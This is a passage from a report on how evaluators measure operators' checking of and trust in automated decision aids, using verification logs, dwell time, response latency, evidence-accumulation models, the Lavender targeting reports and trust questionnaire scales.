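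The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 participants who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard.

Of the 18 participants who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch it, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The usual account of complacency predicts that they would have skipped these checks. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

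The researchers ran another experiment to find out what information these people had taken in. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and the 2012 paper covers the same data. The participants were 88 students, who all used the aid that carried out the repair. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the program stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown.

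Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. The fifth could describe the contradiction but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

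Manzey and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for people who keep checking but stop paying attention to what the checks show. That explanation fits the unchanged viewing times, though it rests on very few people. The failure could also have been partly one of memory, because the study relied on recall questions. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct the reading from it and report a normal flow because the diagnosis implies one.

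Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading, so their clicks did not reveal that they had been misled. In the variant with Elepfandt, the share was about a fifth. A high completeness score is therefore only weak evidence that an operator was not misled, though a low score is a warning sign.

The viewing times suggest a further measure for the field. Once ground truth is available, an evaluator can compare how long an analyst viewed images that the aid labeled incorrectly with how long they viewed those it labeled correctly. An analyst who reads the imagery attentively should take longer when it contradicts the label. The images compared must be similarly difficult, because haze both causes the aid to mislabel images and makes them slower to read.

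Seeing the aid fail early also made participants check more thoroughly. In the long sessions, which had 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met a wrong one at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and those who had not opened 92.0%. The experiment does not establish that these extra checks prevented errors. Across all the sessions, 2 of the 44 participants with an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, against 9 of the 44 without one, but almost all of that difference came from the short sessions. In the long sessions, where the researchers compared checking, 2 participants with an early failure and 3 without one followed the wrong diagnosis.

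### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to the standard used so far, which counts anything less than a full check of every output as a shortfall. If an aid is nearly always right and the operator has other work to do, checking it less often may be the best policy. In his view, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal operator would in the same circumstances, so nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out the ideal rate.

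Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues borrowed from Moray the idea of comparing people with a standard. Their standard specifies which readings make up a full check, but it does not establish whether a full check is worth the effort every time, which was also part of Moray's question.

A simple calculation shows what the other half involves. Checking a label is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, d the share of wrong labels that a check would catch, L the cost of leaving a wrong label in place and c the cost of the check. The formula assumes that checking never leads the analyst to change a correct label.

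In the earlier example, the aid mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors, and each error left in place wastes 30 minutes of someone's time later. If all the vehicles are alike, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 minutes, or 144 seconds, so the analyst should check every label. Checking would stop being worthwhile only if the aid were right more than about 98.6% of the time.

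Now suppose the aid is less accurate in haze. It is wrong on 1% of the 800 vehicles with clear images, which makes 8 errors, and the other 92 errors are among the 200 vehicles in haze. Checking a vehicle in haze saves 11 minutes on average, while checking a clear one takes 20 seconds and saves only about 14.

| Policy | Time spent checking | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 100 | 3,000 minutes |
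| Check everything | 333 minutes | 20 | 933 minutes |
| Check the 200 hazy vehicles | 67 minutes | 26 | 859 minutes |
| Check 200 vehicles at random | 67 minutes | 84 | 2,587 minutes |

An analyst following the best policy in the table has a verification rate of only 20%, and would look badly complacent if the standard were a full check every time. An analyst who has the same rate but picks vehicles at random does three times as badly. The evaluator therefore needs to know which labels the analyst checked, and whether the analyst could have told before opening the raw image that some were riskier than others, for instance from the aid's confidence score.

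L, the loss from an uncorrected error, is hard to estimate in military work because nobody can convert a strike on a civilian vehicle into minutes. The evaluator can still use the formula to find how large L must be for checking to be worthwhile. For the clear vehicles, the threshold is about 42 minutes of work. An error in a label that feeds a traffic count may fall below it, but an error in a label that could lead to a strike is plainly above it, so a verification rate of 20% is a serious shortfall in that case.

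Estimates of p can also go out of date. If the unit moves and the aid starts mislabeling 5% of clear vehicles, checking one would save 72 seconds, well over the time the check takes, but an analyst who never opens clear images could not notice the change. A sensible policy therefore includes some checks that look wasteful individually, because they show whether the aid is still as good as the analyst thinks.

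*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a model of this general kind to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks and automation handled one. In that model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. The calculation above can give the same result, though this may seem at odds with Moray's argument. With identical vehicles, the analyst should check every label whether the aid is right 70% or 90% of the time. A change in reliability alters the best policy only when it crosses the point at which checking stops being worthwhile.

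The model also changed the interpretation of some earlier results. Participants with consistently reliable automation had monitored it poorly, which looked like complacency. By the model's measure, their monitoring was less efficient than that of others, but it improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. The same reasoning applies to the students who gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as learning to check efficiently, although a score that counted both kinds of reading would have shown complacency rising from block to block.

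A heavier workload also raises c, because the 20 seconds spent checking one label are taken from other tasks. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. A fall in checking during a busy watch could therefore be a reasonable response to pressure, a lapse of attention, or some of each. To tell which, an evaluator needs a record of the operator's other tasks.

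### Clicks, open windows and gaze

Evaluators use three signals as evidence that an operator looked at the raw data: a click that opens it, the time its window stays open, and the direction of the operator's gaze. Reports sometimes call all three "checking" or "attention", but they can give completely different results.

| What the analyst does | Clicks to open | Window time | Gaze on the image |
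|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the image, glances at it, then answers the radio | 1 | 35 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Keeps the image on a second screen all shift and glances across | 0 | The whole shift | 1 second |
| Opens a hazy image, studies it and gives up | 1 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Opens the image and looks at it while thinking about the last case | 1 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

A click is easy to log and has a definite time, so it is the best signal of whether a check came before a decision. It works well in the life-support simulation because the readings are hidden until the operator clicks. Most real workstations do not hide the raw data this way. If the raw image is always on display, an analyst can check every label without clicking. If the software opens the image automatically with each label, or refuses a decision until the analyst has opened it, every analyst will appear in the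 log to have checked every label, and analysts may click only because they have to.

Hiding the image until the analyst clicks would give a cleaner log, but each check would take more effort, so analysts may check less than they normally do. This method suits a test session better than an operational shift.

The time a window is open overstates how long the analyst looked at the image if the analyst turned away. The simulation limits this error by closing each reading after 10 seconds. On a workstation without such a limit, evaluators can exclude time when another window covers the image, and can record zooming and panning, which show that the analyst was present. They should also report the median, because a few images left open over a meal break can double the average.

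Eye tracking comes closest to measuring raw-data dwell as defined here, because it separates the two seconds the operator spent looking at the data from the 35 seconds the window was open. It also records the glance at the second screen. But eye trackers need calibration, and head movements, glasses, visors and changing light can all interrupt the recording. An evaluator who counts missing gaze data as time spent looking elsewhere will underestimate how much operators check the raw data, perhaps mostly among those who wear glasses. Eye tracking can also miss a change that the operator noticed in peripheral vision.

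Even a perfect eye tracker could not show that the operator understood what was on the screen. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still got the mode wrong. Similarly, an eye tracker would record that an analyst looked at an image even if the analyst was thinking about the previous case.

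Long dwell is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the analyst is checking carefully, that the image is hard, or that the analyst is tired. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study by Schriver, Morrow and colleagues in which pilots who gave more attention to the cues pointing to a failure made more accurate decisions. Those pilots spent the extra time on the right information when it mattered, so long dwell on every image would not mean the same thing.

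The images that analysts label without the aid, which are used to measure their unaided accuracy, also provide a baseline for interpreting dwell time on each kind of image. Suppose an analyst spends 12 seconds on a hazy vehicle without the aid and 3 seconds with it. The saving may be legitimate, because the aid's box shows the analyst where to look. But if dwell time falls to 3 seconds for both clear and hazy vehicles, the analyst has probably stopped adjusting the check to the image, which is harder to justify.

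### Visible checks in everyday AI use

The laboratory participants knew they were in an experiment and had been told to check. Everyday chatbot use gives some idea of what people do without those conditions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and similar systems. Each exchange is a chatbot's answer and the user's next message.

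They used a language model to sort those messages. A user checks by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", challenges by disputing the answer or offering a correction, and accepts by carrying on without doing either. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the exchanges because they contained no claim that the user engaged with. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 exchanges.

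Conversations varied widely around that average. Among those with at least five usable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had questioning rates of about 71% or more. Users were also 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before. Comparing exchanges within the same conversation removed most of that link, with estimates ranging from slightly negative to about 8 points. Questioning one answer therefore did little to make a user question the next, and the link mostly reflected some conversations containing more questioning throughout. An evaluator who pools a whole unit's logs could similarly mistake the difference between a careful analyst and a careless one for a habit that builds up over a shift.

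The 28.7% figure combines checks with challenges, and a user can challenge an answer from memory without looking anything up. The figure is therefore not a verification rate in the sense used for the life-support experiments. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure also sends the question back to the system that made the claim, whereas an analyst who opens a raw image can compare it with the label. Although 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, so users often had no source to open.

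The model's sorting of messages adds some uncertainty. One reviewer checked samples and agreed with 89% of the messages labelled as checks and 92% of those labelled as challenges, but nobody measured how many checks the model had missed. The sample is also selective. It includes only conversations that people chose to share, and it leaves out every answer the user did not reply to, such as one copied into a report before the user closed the window.

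The records do not include clicks on sources or independent searches, so a user who spent ten minutes confirming an answer on another website and then moved on counts as having accepted it. Similarly, if a military analyst phones a colleague or consults a paper map before confirming a label, and nobody records those steps, the log entry will look the same as one from an analyst who checked nothing.

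## Response latency

Response latency is the time between the aid's output appearing and the operator's response. Evaluators can calculate it from any time-stamped log, without hiding the raw data or fitting an eye tracker. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, lists response time among five behavioural measures that an earlier review highly recommended for aeromedical settings.

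A single latency covers several activities, and the operator may skip some of them or do them before the clock starts. A quick "confirm" therefore does not necessarily mean blind faith in the aid, or a slow one a careful check.

### The parts of a response time

Detection 412, the vehicle in the earlier log entry, took the analyst seven seconds.

| Part | What the analyst does | Time stamps for detection 412 |
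|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that a new label has appeared | Label appears at 02:06:31 |
| Reading | Takes in "military, confidence 0.87" | None |
| Inspecting | Studies the raw image | Image open from 02:06:33 to 02:06:36 |
| Deciding | Settles on an answer | None |
| Executing | Moves the cursor and presses "confirm" | Response at 02:06:38 |

The time stamps split the seven seconds into three intervals. In the first two seconds, the analyst noticed the label, read it and opened the image. The image was open for the next three. The last two cover pressing the button and perhaps some deciding, though the analyst may have decided while the image was open or before opening it. If the log had recorded only the times of the label and the response, an evaluator could not have divided the seven seconds.

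Evaluators can estimate execution time separately by having analysts press whichever button the screen indicates. Decision time is harder to isolate because deciding has no visible start or end. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* describes how researchers combined detailed gaze recordings with air traffic controllers' inputs to infer whether a controller was detecting a conflict, planning a solution, carrying it out or monitoring the result. The method worked well but needed a very large amount of data.

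Waiting time can greatly inflate measured latency when labels queue up. Suppose ten labels appear at once and the analyst spends three seconds on each. Their latencies range from 3 seconds for the first label to 30 for the last, with an average of 16.5. For a label that was already waiting, the evaluator should measure latency from the analyst's previous response.

### Three kinds of fast acceptance

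The same response latency can reflect unexamined reliance or the analyst's own judgement. Suppose an analyst confirms three labels, each two seconds after it appears. The analyst confirms the first without checking the image, which is unexamined reliance. The second label is on a tank in the open, in an image clear enough for the analyst to recognise it in two seconds. The third is on a truck that the analyst had studied for half a minute and identified before the label appeared.

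To recognise the second case, an evaluator needs to compare the response time with how long analysts spend on similar vehicles without the aid. The third case requires a record of what was on the screen before the label appeared.

A good aid can also make careful work faster. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people tried to identify a hostile ship. Those who took more steps, and so more time, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). But people took an average of 15.9 steps with an automated aid and 20.0 without it, and they were more accurate with the aid. An evaluator who treated 20 steps as the sign of a thorough search would have criticised people who used the aid, even though they worked faster and more accurately.

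### Why averages mislead

If 70% of an analyst's acceptances take 3 seconds and 30% take 12, the mean of 5.7 seconds describes neither group, and the median of 3 seconds describes only the larger one.

If the mean falls to 4.8 seconds the next month, the analyst may have become about 16% faster at everything, which practice could explain. Or the analyst may now accept 80% of labels in 3 seconds and still spend 12 seconds on each of the rest. A histogram of response times in one-second bins would distinguish the two.

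Hospitals have the same problem with software that interrupts doctors with prescription warnings. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring the time from a warning's appearance to its dismissal. They calculated it for 25,965 drug interaction warnings recorded over three years. The median was 8 seconds, but times ranged from 1 second to 4,913 seconds (almost 82 minutes). The longest time most likely means that someone left the screen, yet it adds as much to the total as 614 warnings of 8 seconds each.

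The most frequent warnings had shorter median dwell times than warnings that appeared only once. This could be alert fatigue, where doctors dismiss warnings out of habit. But a doctor who has seen the same warning fifty times may also know its content and have already taken it into account.

A doctor's next action after an alert helps to interpret how long they spent on it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a mean of 26 seconds and a median of 15. A doctor who closes an alert after five seconds and opens the record is following it up, but the five seconds alone would look like a dismissal.

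The evaluator also has to know whether the alert called for any action. Doctors went straight to the record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medication, but after 28% of those that only gave information.

### Modelling the decision as a race

Psychologists can learn more from response times by analysing them together with the answers. Evidence-accumulation models treat a decision as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer builds up while the person looks at the display, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. In the simplest case,

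response time = non-decision time + threshold ÷ rate

Non-decision time covers taking in the display and pressing the key. The threshold represents caution, since a higher one makes answers slower and usually more accurate. Each answer's rate depends on how strongly the evidence favours it. Rates and starting points vary randomly between decisions, so the answer with less evidence behind it sometimes wins, which is how the model accounts for errors.

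Researchers estimate these quantities from the pattern of right and wrong answers and the full spread of response times. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* gives the example of two people, one slower and more accurate than the other. Accuracy alone suggests that the slower person is better at the task, and speed alone suggests that they are worse. The model may show that the two are equally able and that the slower one is more cautious.

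In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used such a model to examine how advice affects the race. Advice could speed up the build-up of evidence for the recommended answer, which they call excitation, and could also slow it for the other answer, which they call inhibition.

The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers and leaves out random variation. In the example, the truck is civilian, the threshold is 10 units, and non-decision time is half a second. Without advice, evidence for "civilian" grows by 4 units a second and evidence for "military" by 2. Advice changes one of these rates by 1 unit a second.

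| | Rate for "civilian" | Rate for "military" | Time to answer "civilian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | 2 | 3.0 seconds |
| Correct advice, excitation | 5 | 2 | 2.5 seconds |
| Correct advice, inhibition | 4 | 1 | 3.0 seconds |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 4 | 3 | 3.0 seconds |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 3 | 2 | 3.8 seconds |

Excitation and inhibition both widen the gap between the two rates when the advice is right, which makes errors rarer, and narrow it when the advice is wrong, which makes errors more common. But excitation speeds up correct answers when the advice is right, while inhibition slows them down when it is wrong. Excitation is also more dangerous because, if it is strong enough, the advice can carry an answer to the threshold without any evidence from the image. Inhibition cannot do this because it only holds an answer back.

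The experiment had 24 participants, students and members of the public with an average age of 22. Each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft on a simulated air traffic display, with eight seconds per pair to say whether the two would pass too close to each other. For half the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. Wrongly accepting its advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as wrongly rejecting it. The instructions warned them that the penalty for wrongly accepting advice was much larger, but they did not know the exact amount.

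The researchers compared decisions made with the aid to unaided decisions about matching pairs of aircraft.

| | Accuracy | Mean time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Matching pairs without advice | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Matching pairs without advice | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slowed them by almost half a second. This is the pattern expected from inhibition, and the fitted model supported this interpretation, with a little excitation, much more inhibition and hardly any change in caution. People apparently still needed evidence from the display before they could answer. They also relied on the aid to some extent, since wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points.

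Participants may have shown this restraint because following wrong advice carried a heavy penalty and because the aid was about as accurate as they were. *Automated decision aids (2023)* later compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser. They accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's advice, and those who did so more also reported more trust in it.

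*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people generally start to use excitation when the aid is more reliable than they are. This is worrying for military evaluators, because an aid that outperforms its operators is the kind a force would want to buy.

The model would be hard to apply to most military logs because it needs many decisions from each person under each condition. It also describes a single quick choice, so it doesn't fit an analyst who opens two views and answers the radio in between. For studies too small to model, Strickland and colleagues suggest checking whether correct advice raises accuracy, and whether wrong advice lowers accuracy and slows people down.

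Slower responses can also come from general wariness. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to accept or reject advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or other people. In two experiments with 46 participants each, people took 90 and 47 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice, although in most conditions they accepted it about as often as the human advice. The researchers attribute the delay to a higher decision threshold, though the evidence for this was weaker in the second experiment. If a unit slows down after hearing about an accident with its aid, the analysts may be more cautious without getting better information from the images.

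### Better tests of fast responses

An evaluator can identify unexamined acceptances by finding the minimum feasible inspection time, the shortest time in which anyone could learn something useful from the raw data. The evaluator shows analysts a set of images without the aid's labels but with its box around each vehicle, so that they don't have to search, then groups their answers by speed. If half the vehicles were military, the results might look like this.

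| Time to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 51% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 68% |
| Over 4 seconds | 87% |

Answers given in under two seconds are no better than guesses. An analyst who confirms a label that quickly probably took no information from the image after the label appeared, though they may have looked at the vehicle earlier. A slower response does not prove that the analyst checked the image. The analyst took seven seconds on detection 412 and still confirmed a wrong label. Analysts who know the cut-off can also wait before they click.

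Evaluators should be careful about copying how experimenters clean their data. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students decide whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The researchers dropped responses faster than 0.1 seconds or slower than 1.5 seconds. They also excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when a generally reliable aid misled them on difficult shapes, reasoning that these students were not engaging with the task. That exclusion may be sensible in a study of how people process shapes, but operators who responded this way would be of most interest in a military evaluation.

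Evaluators can also test whether latency rises with the difficulty of the case. The students in that experiment took longer over the difficult shapes. As with dwell time, it is a warning sign if an analyst's latency is the same for clear and hazy vehicles. Evaluators should rate difficulty by how analysts perform without the aid. If they use the aid's confidence score instead and the analyst can see it, a slow response may only mean that a low score made the analyst hesitate.

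The most direct test is to compare, as with dwell time, how long the analyst takes to respond when the aid is wrong and when it is right. Responses were slower when the aid was wrong in both the study by Zhang and colleagues and the aircraft experiment, but these results cover only correct answers, where people had resisted the wrong advice. In a field log, the evaluator should separate the aid's errors that the analyst caught from those they accepted. If the analyst took no longer to accept wrong labels than correct ones, they may never have noticed the contradiction.

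The cases must again be equally difficult. The aircraft experiment ensured this by using matching pairs, and a field evaluator can control for difficulty by comparing hazy images only with other hazy images.

People may have examined the images even if their response times to correct and wrong advice do not detectably differ. In the first X-ray experiment, people responded 125 milliseconds faster to correct advice than to wrong advice. In the second, there was no detectable difference, but people accepted 84% of the correct advice and only 22% of the wrong advice, so they clearly used the images.

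This test also becomes weaker as the aid improves. Suppose an analyst's latencies typically vary by about 4 seconds. With 100 errors in 1,000 labels, a difference of about 0.8 seconds would be distinguishable from chance. With only 10 errors, the difference would have to be about 2.5 seconds. Evaluators of a very accurate aid would therefore need to pool many analysts' logs or add known errors in a test session.

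### Reports of 20-second target checks

The best-known claim about response latency in military AI comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine, which published it with Local Call, attributes the account to six Israeli intelligence officers. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024).

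The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the system's data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. The Conversation quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law. The investigation, however, reported that officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence. The two sides therefore disagree about what the rules were, which written orders could settle but response times could not.

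The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, not a measurement from a log. It does not show how much the times varied, how many officers worked this way, or whether someone else had already examined the file. Whether 20 seconds is long enough also depends on the check. It is plenty of time to recognise a tank in a clear image, but hardly enough to read through the intelligence on a person.

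If the account is accurate, the check the officer made is stronger evidence of reliance than the 20 seconds it took. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the system had a 10% error rate, and that its mistakes included marking someone with the same name as a Hamas member or someone who had inherited a phone number. Checking that the target is male would miss both mistakes whenever the wrong person was a man, even if the officer spent two minutes on it.

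Logs could record which files each officer opened, for how long, and how often officers rejected a target. The rejection rate might be the most informative of these. If 10 of every 100 targets were wrong and officers approved 98, they approved at least eight wrong ones, however long they took.

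## Trust questionnaires and how they are scored

A log shows what operators did with an aid, but evaluators have to ask operators what they think of it. Most use a trust scale, a set of statements that people rate with numbers. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

### How researchers build a scale

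The most widely used trust scale is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report for the US Air Force, explains how they made it.

1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words had to do with trust. They also described trust in their own words, which gave the researchers more terms. The researchers kept 96.
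2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some had trust in general in mind, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems.
3. The researchers picked 30 of the most strongly related words and had 30 people rate the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. These people were also split between the three kinds of trust, so only ten of them had automated systems in mind.
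4. A cluster analysis grouped the words that people found similar, and the researchers wrote a statement for each of 12 groups. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, led to a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome.

Scale builders then usually give the statements to a large group of people and run a factor analysis on the answers. A factor is a hidden quantity that would explain why answers to several statements rise and fall together, and a statement's loading is how strongly it is linked to the factor. If people who call an aid reliable also call it dependable, but are no more likely to call it familiar, the first two statements will load on one factor and the third will not.

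In the last stage, validation, researchers check the scores against something other than the scale itself. Scores should be higher for a good system than for a bad one, and should be related to other measures of trust. Jian and colleagues called their checklist a proposal and suggested a stricter test, in which researchers would make a system worse and see whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower.

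### Why consistent answers do not predict behaviour

Before validating a scale, researchers usually report its internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the different items agree. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary equally, it is

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha rises when a scale gets longer, even if the items are no better. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84.

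Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha above 0.8 for an established scale but below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high value suggests that items repeat each other. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation of the 12-item checklist, found alphas of 0.94 and 0.95. With 12 items, those alphas imply an average correlation between items of about 0.6, above the range of 0.15 to 0.50 that Razin and Feigh consider healthy. The same study produced a three-item short form with an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so people were giving almost the same answer to all three items.

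Alpha is calculated only from the questionnaire answers, so it cannot show whether they are related to anything else. Suppose an evaluator wrote twelve items about how modern the aid's screen looks. Analysts who like the design would rate it highly on all twelve, and alpha might reach 0.95, but the scores could still be useless for predicting who opens the raw image. Random error in the answers weakens any correlation with behaviour, so the correlation should not exceed the square root of the scale's reliability. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, an alpha of 0.94 puts this limit at about 0.97, but the actual correlation could be anywhere below it, including zero.

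The 2025 validation also tested the scores against other measures. In its first two studies, 540 Americans recruited online read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. One study varied how well the application performed, and the other varied its integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. For every application, people trusted the better version more, by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Trust scores and a few other variables explained over 70% of the variation in intentions to use the application.

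This is good evidence that the checklist reflects how trustworthy a system seems, but much weaker evidence about reliance, because nobody used a system. The questions about intentions also came straight after the trust items and had a similar seven-point format, so participants' wish to appear consistent could have raised the correlation. The researchers call for studies that measure behaviour.

### The main instruments

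The 12-item checklist has seven statements that express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five that express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, the evaluator subtracts each distrust rating from 8 and averages all twelve numbers.

Wojton and colleagues developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) at the Institute for Defense Analyses for use in defence testing. Its nine items measure how well people understand the system and how well they think it performs. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the developers checked that the items fit this two-part structure and compared the scores with existing trust measures. Keeping the two scores separate is useful because a low score on each calls for a different remedy. An analyst who doesn't understand the vehicle labeller may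 need training, but if an analyst understands it and still rates its performance as poor, the labeller may in fact perform badly.

Moritz Körber's longer scale has 19 items. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists them, including "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". A military operator may not know who developed the aid, so an average over all 19 items could partly reflect guesses about the developer.

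Propensity scales measure dispositional trust. Merritt and colleagues' scale asks people to rate six items, such as "My tendency to trust machines is high", from 1 to 7. Evaluators can give it to operators before they see the aid, to help separate temperament from what operators later learn. In the 2025 validation, the tendency to trust machines was usually related to trust in a particular application, while the tendency to trust other people mostly was not.

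All these scales take too long to fill in during a busy task, so researchers often use a single question, such as "How much do you trust the system?" Some add a question about the operator's confidence in doing the task alone, which also affects reliance.

Munjal Desai developed an even quicker method, in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It interrupts the task very little, but it does not record the size of a change. If an analyst reports three rises and one fall, the total is plus two, even if the rises were slight and the fall followed a label that nearly got someone killed.

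| Instrument | Items | What it measures | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 | Trust and distrust in a system | One average, or one each for trust and distrust |
| Short form of the checklist | 3 | Confidence, reliability and trust | One average |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding and performance | One for each |
| Körber's scale | 19 | Several aspects, including reliability, understanding and the developers' intentions | One for each aspect, or one average |
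| Machine trust propensity | 6 | General tendency to trust machines | One average |
| Single rating | 1 | Trust at that moment | The rating itself |

### Faults in the most popular scale

Researchers have examined the faults of the 12-item checklist more closely than those of other scales because so many studies use it. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the checklist skews people's answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered, so the bias may have affected many results.

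The wording and order of the items may cause this skew. The checklist has more trust items than distrust items, so a person who carelessly marks 7 for everything gets a score of 4.5. With six items of each kind, the score would be 4, the middle of the scale. Gutzwiller and colleagues found a skew toward trust even though the five distrust items come first, and Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can make people suspicious.

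A constant bias in a questionnaire would cancel out when an evaluator uses it to compare two aids. The bias would matter if a force required an average trust score of at least 5 before fielding an aid, because part of that score would come from the bias.

Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is just low trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because the more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely they related it to distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems. But this correlation was between average ratings of words, and different people rated them for trust and for distrust. It shows that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but not that an operator who trusts a particular aid has no distrust of it.

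When people rate actual systems, their answers usually form two factors. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and found that a single factor fitted the answers poorly, while separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The 2025 validation also found two factors, although "I am wary of the system" loaded on both. These invented scores show why it matters:

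| | Average of the seven trust items | Average of the five distrust items | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Analyst B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Analyst A might be very confident in the aid's labels on ordinary traffic but strongly suspect that it mislabels decoys, while Analyst B has no strong opinion. The single score doesn't show this difference, though A's suspicion is probably the most useful information in either questionnaire.

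But the second factor may come from how the items are worded. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others miss that an item is negative. Either would make the negative items group together even if trust and distrust were one attitude. The 2025 validation could not rule this out. Evaluators can report the two averages separately without settling this question, and they can still calculate the single score.

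Razin and Feigh say that the checklist's statements come from the word groups for trust between people, not the groups for trust in machines. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database noticed the same mismatch. However, the two diagram labels in the 1998 report may simply have been swapped, in which case the statements came from the right groups. According to the report's text, "suspicion" belonged with "distrust" and "mistrust" when people thought about automated systems, but this grouping appears in the diagram labelled as trust between people. The text and diagrams disagree in the same way about "fidelity".

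The database's reviewers also point out that the original participants rated single words, while the finished scale consists of sentences. The researchers did not report how they turned the words into sentences, and it is unclear whether they tested the sentences.

### Changing the items

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the checklist to suit their system, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers this scale, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Even the 2025 validation used "the AI assistant" in some items.

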